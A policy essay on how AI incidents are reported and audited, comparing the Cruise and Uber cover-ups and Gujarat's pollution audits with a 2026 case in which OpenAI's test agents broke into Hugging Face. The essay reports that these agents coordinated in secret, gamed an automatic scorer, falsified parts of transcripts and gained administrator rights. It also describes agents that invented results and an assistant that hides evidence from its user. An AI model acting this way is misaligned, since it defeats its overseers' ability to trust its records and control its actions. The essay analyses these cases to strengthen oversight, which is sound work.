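An AI employee might likewise delay reporting a false total so that it grows and leads to a larger fine. A regulator could reduce awards for unjustified delay. It could also follow the SEC, which treats a report as made on the date the employee first reported internally, if the employee also reports to the SEC within 120 days.

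Some reports will be malicious, and others will be mistaken because an engineer who sees an unexplained job may not know that another team declared it. Paying whistleblowers only after a violation is proven removes most of the profit from inventing one, but an innocent company would still bear the cost of an investigation. The regulator could limit that cost by first checking the claim against cloud bills or an outside copy of the logs.

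Developers also reasonably fear losing trade secrets, but an informant reporting a false compute record rarely needs to take model weights, source code or any other secrets. With a job number, a date and the name of the cluster, the regulator would know which records to request.

### If fewer people see the evidence

The Caribbean Princess scheme needed several engineers, and one of them objected. If each person who knows about a false training log has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64% when 20 people know and about 14% when three know. The real figures would differ because colleagues influence one another, but a company that needs fewer people to run its training has fewer people who might object.

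*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that as AI systems take over research work, employees may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot misconduct. It proposes giving those systems a channel for reporting what they find. In one example, an assistant reads a user's earlier sessions and finds requests to leave a known test failure out of an incident report, soften a safety document, and prepare answers for an outside audit that contradict internal data. The assistant would finish a legitimate task without mentioning its suspicions, and record the evidence where reviewers could see it but the user could not.

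An AI system could read far more logs than any engineer, and it would not risk losing shares or a visa by reporting what it found. But *AIs as Whistleblowers* acknowledges that such systems could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, or that somebody could feed them fabricated evidence against a colleague. A workspace hidden from users might also let a misbehaving system plan there. Anthropic's models sometimes try to report wrongdoing unprompted. The company treats this as unintended behaviour, and advises against giving the models both powerful tools and apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing.

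Reports from AI systems would also be less reliable if executives were responsible for the falsification, because the company trains these systems, writes their instructions and decides who receives their reports. The changes to Grok's prompt showed how easily an insider can alter such instructions. The reports could still help a board catch an engineer or a middle manager. To catch executives, it would be safer to keep some people outside their control who can read and understand the raw logs, even after the company no longer needs those people to run its training.

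## Incident reports that left out facts at Cruise and Uber

In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging by the next morning, yet the company left it out of two reports to the road-safety regulator. On the ship Caribbean Princess, by contrast, a single engineer who knew about the false records exposed them. In 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber did not report a theft of some 57 million records to its regulator, because its security chief had treated the theft as paid research.

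### What Cruise knew, showed and wrote

A human driver hit the pedestrian at about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the company's response from more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former staff and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission. The *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement between Cruise and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers the company's written reports.

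| Time | What people at Cruise knew | What officials saw or received |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, 3:45 a.m. | An engineering director told a chat channel with 77 members that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian underneath | Early notices described only the collision |
| From 6:00 a.m. | A crisis meeting and a meeting of senior leaders discussed the dragging, and the full 45-second video became available | An e-mail to the head of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) left it out |
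| 10:30 a.m. | Staff had prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it | NHTSA saw a video that cut out before the dragging, and nobody mentioned it |
| 11:30 a.m. | The same | The DMV saw a video over a poor connection, and nobody mentioned the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | The same | NHTSA received the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | The lawyers reviewing the report knew, but its author did not | The one-day report left out the dragging |
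| 10 or 11 October | The same | The ten-day report said there were no updates |
| 3 November | GM had urged Cruise to add the missing facts | A third report described the dragging |

Cruise and the DMV still disagree about how much of the video was shown at the 11:30 meeting. The DMV says it ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered the full version being played, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of the presenter's computer could not establish which account was right.

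A paralegal wrote the one-day report. He sent his draft to his supervisor, Andrew Rubenstein, and to the two people whose approval company policy required, Alicia Fenrick (the deputy general counsel) and the communications director. Rubenstein and Fenrick, both lawyers, knew about the dragging. A colleague's notes from that morning record Fenrick's view of it as the "biggest issue candidly", and Rubenstein had written that the video cut out before the car moved again. The edits to the draft changed "launched" to "deflected" in the description of what the other car did to the pedestrian, and removed a line about the Cruise car being undamaged. Quinn Emanuel found that nobody discussed adding the dragging.

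The ten-day report went wrong because of a more ordinary misunderstanding. Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether there was anything new to report. He asked three colleagues for updates, "in particular" on the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her medical condition, but the paralegal took this as an answer about the whole incident. He checked the company's incident database, saw no updates, and filed the same account again.

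Some staff told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the form covered only the collision, but its instructions call for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Later in October, Rubenstein drafted an explanation for employees in which he wrote that Cruise had shown NHTSA the full video at the meeting. This contradicted his own message from the day of the meeting. Cruise did not use the draft.

### The review's finding on intent and the prosecutors' charge

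Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. The report does include some evidence against its own conclusion, since interviewees had heard second-hand that someone at the DMV meeting was relieved that officials had not noticed the dragging, and had said something like "we dodged a bullet".

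In November 2024, prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Prosecutors can revive the case if Cruise breaks the agreement's terms within three years.

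Cruise's admission is good evidence that the report was false, but weaker evidence about what any particular employee intended. The fine was only $500,000, so Cruise had a strong reason to avoid a trial, where prosecutors would have had to prove intent.

Cruise also paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and California's utilities commission $112,500, a figure given in Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The three payments total about $2.1 million. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars on 24 October 2023, which presumably cost the company far more. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA, it added missing details to four of them. Those four crashes were minor, but the missing details suggest that the October omission was partly a habit.

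### How Uber turned a theft into research

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers to find security weaknesses and report them to the company. The hackers who got into Uber's systems in October 2016 did not have the company's permission. They found login keys in Uber's private code and used them to download data from its cloud storage, including the driving-licence numbers of about 600,000 people, according to Judge McKeown's appeal court opinion in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber's Former Security Chief Convicted of 2016 Data Breach Cover-Up* (2022) puts the total at 57 million customer and driver records.

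The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices how American companies protect consumers' data, was already investigating Uber over a very similar breach from 2014. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief and a deputy general counsel, had testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data, but the data stolen in 2016 was unencrypted.

Sullivan and a group of staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 under the bug bounty programme. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that Sullivan helped draft. The agreement described the hack as research and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded anything. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel, although he told other employees that he had. He then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored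 data was encrypted.

In 2017 Sullivan told Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had taken no data. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public, more than a year after it happened. Uber also fired Craig Clark, its legal director for security.

### Sullivan's conviction and defence

On 5 October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's inquiry and of misprision, the crime of concealing a known felony. His appeal brief, *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024), presents the episode as a security incident that Uber resolved through its bug bounty programme. According to Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney*, his lawyer told the appeal judges that Uber's own counsel had testified that paying the hackers made their access authorised. Sullivan also argued that he had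 no personal duty to inform the FTC, and that the trial judge should have told the jury to look for a specific link, or "nexus", between his conduct and the inquiry.

The court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. McKeown wrote that permission has to exist at the time of access, so a later agreement cannot supply it. She added that an agreement really meant to make the access legal would have described that access accurately. It did not matter whether Sullivan himself had a duty to tell the FTC, because Uber admittedly had one and he had caused the company to breach it. An earlier decision of the same court ruled out his nexus argument.

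Sullivan then petitioned the Supreme Court over the nexus instruction. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), lists the petition for the justices' conference of 25 June 2026. The petition concerns only the obstruction charge, so even a complete win would not obviously undo the misprision conviction.

### Who decided and who knew

| | Cruise | Uber |
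|---|---|---|
| Fault | Omission: a report without the worst fact | Relabelling: a theft filed as research, so no report |
| Who decided | Nobody on record; a paralegal drafted and two lawyers did not add the dragging | Sullivan and a group of staff |
| Who worked on the wording | The paralegal, Rubenstein, Fenrick and the communications director | Sullivan, among others, on the agreement with the hackers |
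| Who knew | More than 100 employees, including senior leaders | Sullivan's group; Kalanick knew at least of the agreement |
| Who did not know | The paralegal and some of the staff who briefed officials | The general counsel, at least from Sullivan |
| How it came out | The video sent to NHTSA, and a local politician who told Forbes | A new chief executive |

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some of the Cruise employees briefing regulators learned "on the fly" that the pedestrian had been dragged, while watching the video with the regulators. Cruise needed a way to get what its engineers knew to the person writing the report. That would not have helped at Uber, because the person who knew the facts also chose how to label them.

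### What should go into an AI incident report

The two cases point to five safeguards. The AI laws described at the start require very little of this.

| Safeguard | Do the AI reporting laws require it? |
|---|---|
| Raw data attached to the report | Apparently not; the states ask for a "short and plain statement" |
| A fixed period for keeping the evidence | Apparently not for incident logs, though the EU's voluntary code of practice asks for at least five years |
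| Classification by someone outside the responsible team | Apparently not |
| A named person who signs the report | Apparently not |
| Comparison with accounts from victims, police or affected companies | No, although the states must give the public a way to report |

NHTSA had the full video an hour before it received the misleading report, and by 13 October one of its officials had told Cruise that the car's second movement worried the agency. An AI developer could similarly attach a time-stamped record of an AI agent's commands and messages to its report. A rule should fix where that record begins and ends, because Cruise staff also had clips of 4, 12, 14 and 21 seconds, and none of them showed the dragging. For an agent, the record might run from the start of its task until the developer cut off its access. That record could easily fill thousands of pages, so the written report would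 still have to point out what matters, instead of relying, as Cruise's staff did with the video, on the idea that it "speaks for itself".

A developer should keep evidence long enough for somebody to ask for it. If Uber had deleted its access logs after 90 days, they would have been gone long before the breach became public. The developer should stop deleting evidence as soon as anyone opens a file on an event, however the file is labelled. It should also record who viewed the evidence. Cruise's database, which held a contractor's photographs of the blood trail, could show which employees had opened it but not whether they had looked at the photographs.

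Classification matters especially for AI because the state laws do not count a model's deception if a test was designed to provoke it. A team embarrassed by its model could therefore label the event a test afterwards, much as Uber later labeled the hackers researchers. Someone outside the team should classify the event, and should accept the "test" label only if a test plan dated before the event supports it. This person needs access to the logs because the team's summary might leave out the deciding facts.

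A signature is useful if it obliges the signatory to find out what colleagues know. At Cruise, the engineer who had worked out the car's movements should have confirmed the description of the crash before it went to NHTSA. A developer with 24 or 72 hours to report may not know everything yet, but it can list what remains uncertain and ask the engineers again before each update. The three states exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, which makes a responsible signatory more important, because a company could otherwise point to an author who did not know the facts. A signature does little to stop someone like Sullivan, who approved false statements himself.

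The best check on a dishonest signatory is to compare the report with outside accounts. Cruise employees said they had discussed the dragging fully with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments on 3 October, so one telephone call from NHTSA could have revealed what the report lacked. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, that company's logs can be compared with the developer's report. Uber's hackers were also outside witnesses, but they had signed an agreement not to talk. A regulator should therefore ask a developer to disclose any payment or confidentiality agreement connected with an incident, even if the developer has decided not to call it an incident.

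## OpenAI's incident records and the outside investigators of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, asked each agent to attack a sample program through a particular weakness, but some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study its records of the incident, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

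This case shows how far outsiders can check a developer's account when the developer holds most of the evidence. The three researchers did not accuse anyone at OpenAI of falsifying a record, and staff fraud has not been proven.

### What OpenAI let the investigators check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed came from 7 July or later. Each transcript records one agent's reasoning and actions.

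| Part of the story | Did the outside team examine it? |
|---|---|
| Earlier incidents during training | No, outside the agreed scope |
| The agents' messages and the attack on Hugging Face, 7–13 July | Yes, using data that OpenAI supplied |
| The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems | No, outside the agreed scope |
| OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its repairs | No, outside the agreed scope |

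The team could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They could not search the company's systems, but they could ask for more data, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the unreleased model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could no longer use it either.

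METR took no fee. The team did accept free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. For example, it limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. In return, the team could describe the general terms of the arrangement and say at the start whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. The team wrote that it had not. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the team changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

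### How the data became more complete

OpenAI originally invited the team for two days. It invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts on the third visit.

| Visit | Transcripts | Estimated coverage | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack | The main types of message, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
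| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of activity on the main message board | The order of events, and the fact that agents had falsified some transcripts |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. This is a sensible way to find the most dramatic material quickly, but it misses agents that helped in ways nobody thought to search for. Genuine records can still mislead if the company chooses which ones to show, as the short video clips at Cruise could have.

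The team asked for broader data on 3 August. They offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report, and OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

To measure the gap, the team took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team found the author's transcript for only three of those. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six of the fifteen. It then repeated the test on around 300 messages about the attack and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

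The team's second draft, on 7 August, warned that they could be missing important events. Five days later OpenAI invited them back to see a more complete set of transcripts, intended to address the gaps the draft described. OpenAI had selected this set with a simple search that the team could understand and check.

The team repeated the test on another 100 messages with the new set. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more, which left one unexplained. If the transcripts had covered whoever wrote only 95% of the messages, the chance of leaving at most one unexplained would have been about 4%.

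This was a good reconciliation, but both records came from OpenAI, so it was not external confirmation. The test also could not reveal messages that somebody had deleted from the board, or agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same software. The team thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen, but did not check it carefully.

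Hugging Face has its own record of the attack. It reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Checking OpenAI's transcripts against those actions would be a stronger test than checking them against OpenAI's own messages, because OpenAI does not control what Hugging Face's servers recorded.

Cotra said that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to the article in The Indian Express. It learned some of the main features of the agents' organisation only on the last day. If the investigation had ended after two days, as originally planned, the team would not have known that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

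### The critics and the investigators' defence

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was on the team, but he objected that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. In his view, the agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

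OpenAI published its own 38-page report on the same day as the outside team's. OpenAI's report covers the full two months of the incident, but in less depth, while the team examined about a week. The team did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Readers who know that outsiders investigated the incident could easily mistake that investigation for confirmation of OpenAI's whole account.

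Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejected the argument that trade secrets justify such limits. She said outside inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. The comparison is fair, although those inspectors usually have legal powers, while METR and Redwood had only an invitation, which OpenAI could have withdrawn.

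Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR needs good working relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stood by their substantive conclusions, praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions during a busy period, and called the investigation an excellent precedent. OpenAI's spokesperson called it an important precedent.

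The findings about 7–13 July seem credible, mainly because the team tested how complete the data were and published the results. The effect of the pressure they described is harder to judge because, even if the report marks where passages are missing, readers cannot tell whether the investigators softened the wording elsewhere.

METR had asked for much more in a proposal published shortly before the investigation began. The proposal called for letting outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The team could do neither at OpenAI. The terms on redaction have since improved for at least one group. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, must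 consider requests to remove confidential information, but OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

### Transcripts as evidence

Wijk and colleagues found that AI agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale.

Each of these transcripts was mostly genuine, so the 7% figure is not the share of the evidence that was false. The falsified parts that the team found were experiments and were easy to recognise. The team looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They acknowledged that sufficiently successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript, but they would then have expected to see some intermediate cases too. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents improved gradually and that the team's searches would have caught the intermediate cases. An earlier search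 for deception had missed the falsification altogether.

The agents' stated aim was to deceive the test's automatic scorer, and the team found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. The motive matters little to an investigator, because a person who later reads the transcript sees the same false entry that the scorer received.

Investigators need to be more cautious with an AI agent's transcript than with other machine-written logs. They tend to trust such logs more than an employee's memory because they assume a machine has no reason to lie. An agent can have a reason to lie, and like a trader who keeps the record of his own trades, it may be able to influence what the transcript contains.

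The remedy is also similar. A developer should use a system the agent cannot reach to record what the agent does, and compare that record with the transcript. Suppose a transcript shows an agent testing a program on its own machine for ten minutes, while the network equipment recorded it sending two gigabytes of data to an outside address. An investigator can see that the transcript needs explaining without knowing how it came to be wrong. A tamper-evident log would not help if the entry was false when it was written.

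Accidental gaps make this kind of checking harder, because an investigator has to work out whether a machine failed or somebody removed something. Most of the transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because the agents' working environments had restarted and lost some of it, and some seemed to end too early. The team estimated that restarts accounted for the loss of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board.

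The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The team estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked the clock, and checked these estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Such estimates are good enough to work out the general order of events, but they would be much less useful in a dispute about whether an employee had seen a warning before or after an attack began.

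OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. The company says that by 19 July agents had administrator rights over the computers that held it, so they could probably have deleted or edited messages before the copy was made. The team saw agents try to do this but never saw them succeed, and thought it unlikely that the copy had changed in any important way. An automatic daily copy to a separate system would have left much less doubt.

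Once agents are known to falsify transcripts, an engineer who has altered one can blame an agent, and the company may struggle to disprove it. A record of which people and programs had access to the file would help. So would holding the company responsible either way, as the sports tribunal did with Russia's anti-doping agency.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million, 1,300 transcripts would contain about 2.9 billion words, which would take one person reading 250 words a minute almost a century of full-time work.

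The team therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of that model had taken part in the incident, and 122 of the transcripts in the final batch came from them. The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team could check only parts of it.

They made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt wrote that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

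The AI readers also tended to believe the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI, which the team had review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. Control staff at Société Générale made much the same mistake when they accepted Kerviel's explanations of his own trades.

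The team noticed no case of an AI reader lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed one. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also thought that without AI they could not have done the investigation in the time they had, and the size of the data supports this.

To make AI reading more reliable, the investigators could plant false entries in copies of some transcripts and count how many the AI finds. If it finds 40 out of 50, it probably also misses about a fifth of the real falsifications, provided the planted ones are as hard to spot as the real ones. People should also read a random sample of passages, because they cannot learn what the AI overlooks from passages it chose.

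Using another developer's model to read the transcripts would reduce the risk that the reader favours models like itself. But that developer would have to agree to switch off its safety filters, as OpenAI had to do for the team when GPT-5.6 Sol's filters initially got in the way of reading about cyberattacks. OpenAI would also have to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could work on OpenAI's own computers and avoid both problems, though it might be a worse reader.

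### How other incidents came to light

The Hugging Face incident was one of several in 2026 in which AI agents reached systems they should not have. Outsiders learned of them in different ways.

| Incident | How outsiders learned of it | Record outside the developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent activity on a German wiki | Outside researchers found it | The wiki's history of edits |
| OpenAI's agents and an Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI told Australia weeks after learning of it | The portal's access logs |
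| Google's case | Google confirmed it after questions from the press | Logs kept by whoever the agents affected |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and announced the results | Logs kept by the three organisations |

In the Australian case, the warning reached the people running the portal late. For several weeks, only OpenAI knew that they had something to look for. Server logs are often kept for only a limited time, so a late warning can leave the affected organisation without its best means of checking the developer's account. New York's 72-hour deadline would address such a delay only if the event met the law's definition of an incident, which is doubtful when nobody has been hurt.

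Anthropic's disclosure is more encouraging because the company searched for incidents itself. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic, apparently prompted by the Hugging Face attack, checked more than 140,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' live systems. In each case, a configuration mistake had left a supposedly closed test environment connected to the internet.

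Three cases in about 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. An outside auditor who picked 1,000 runs at random would have about a 2% chance of including one. Random sampling is nearly useless for finding events this rare, though it works well for estimating how common a fault is. The auditor would do better to get the network equipment's list of every connection that left a closed test environment and ask Anthropic to explain each one.

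The review also covered test runs, while OpenAI's earlier incidents had happened during training. A company that announces the results of a search should say which activities it searched, because "three incidents" means something different if nobody looked at training.

There are probably many smaller events that the public has not heard about individually. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 cases in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some of the agents had invented results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR non-public information for the report.

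### The European Commission's questions

European Commission officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public. Commissioner Virkkunen acknowledged, however, that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. These statements can both be true, because there were other incidents after July and other companies also had incidents.

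In August, the AI Office sent the largest developers its first formal requests for information, asking about safety measures, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

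On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed afterwards.

The number each company reports will depend on how hard it looked, and a company that hasn't looked properly can honestly report a very low one. OpenAI's first set of transcripts contained a minority of the activity related to the attack, and the team could measure the shortfall only when it checked the set against another record. The Commission should therefore ask how each company searched, which logs it included and what it could not recover.

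It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules would not apply during testing, but would if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some legal experts disagree, and the dispute could end up in court.

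If the companies are right, they could argue that their early briefings were voluntary, which would make it harder to penalise them for incomplete briefings. But both have signed the EU's code of practice, so they have at least promised to report serious incidents. As of October, the Commission had not found that either had broken the Act.

### California's threshold and the missing rules on evidence

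California judged that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold in its law, SB 53. Pho (2026) points out in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the failure to cover the attack a mistake.

The law's definition of an incident explains the result, because nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The falsified transcripts come closer to the exception for models that deceive their developers. But the agents were mainly trying to deceive an automatic scorer, and the state would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

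OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It might not cover agents that post on a public wiki, where there may be no security to get past and nothing confidential to take. A duty to monitor is also weaker than a duty to report, unless the state also changes the definition of a reportable incident.

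U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam has called for mandatory reporting of incidents and containment failures. In an interview quoted in The Indian Express, he said he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure because reporting such events is still voluntary.

None of these changes would necessarily give an investigator better evidence. GovAI's recommendation that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve would help more with the problems Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt ran into. For AI agents, that data should include the time of each action, a copy of the agents' messages stored on a system the agents cannot reach, and a record of every restart that loses part of a transcript. Developers should also have to preserve the model in a form that an authorised investigator can run. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for restricting access to its model,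 but this meant the team could not test how the model would have behaved under different conditions.

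## Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR took no fee from OpenAI but relied on its invitation, while Wirecard paid EY for its audits. Either kind of auditor may lose future work by reporting bad news. Four economists measured the effect of such pressure in Gujarat, an Indian state where factories chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. When someone other than the factories chose and paid the auditors and rechecked their work, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. In late 2026, the main arrangements for auditing AI developers still seem to let the developer choose its auditor.

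### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them little more than a formal review. This happened under rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for filing false reports.

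*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. The researchers studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, putting 233 chosen at random under new rules and leaving the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

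Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke-particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke-particle readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

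"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old rules seem to have favoured this range because it made a factory look compliant but not suspiciously clean. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for smoke particles, while the engineers found that 59% did.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few very high readings at factories under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that factories became much cleaner.

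### What the trial can and cannot show

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more pollution when the factory did not choose and pay them, so the new rules did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms. This is encouraging for AI, where there may be too few qualified auditors to replace those who give in to pressure.

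The trial cannot show which of the new rules mattered most. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each rule separately, and they expected the rules to depend on one another. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if their fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements, and a well-paid auditor whose work was never rechecked could still take a bribe. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, which is some evidence that they helped. But this was a comparison over time, so something else could have changed then.

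About 30% of the factories in each group filed no audit report, often because they said the requirement did not apply to them. A developer that understates its compute could likewise avoid an audit.

Gujarat's regulator changed its guidelines in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, has an interest in presenting the reform as a success. The old system also had good rules on paper, so the new guidelines don't show that auditors have stayed honest since.

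### Rechecking an audit of a training run

A factory's chimney is usually still smoking ten days after the auditor leaves, so an engineer can measure its emissions again without relying on the auditor's report, but a training run has finished by then. If one of the developer's engineers has falsified the training log, a second auditor who reads it will find the same false entry and agree with the first.

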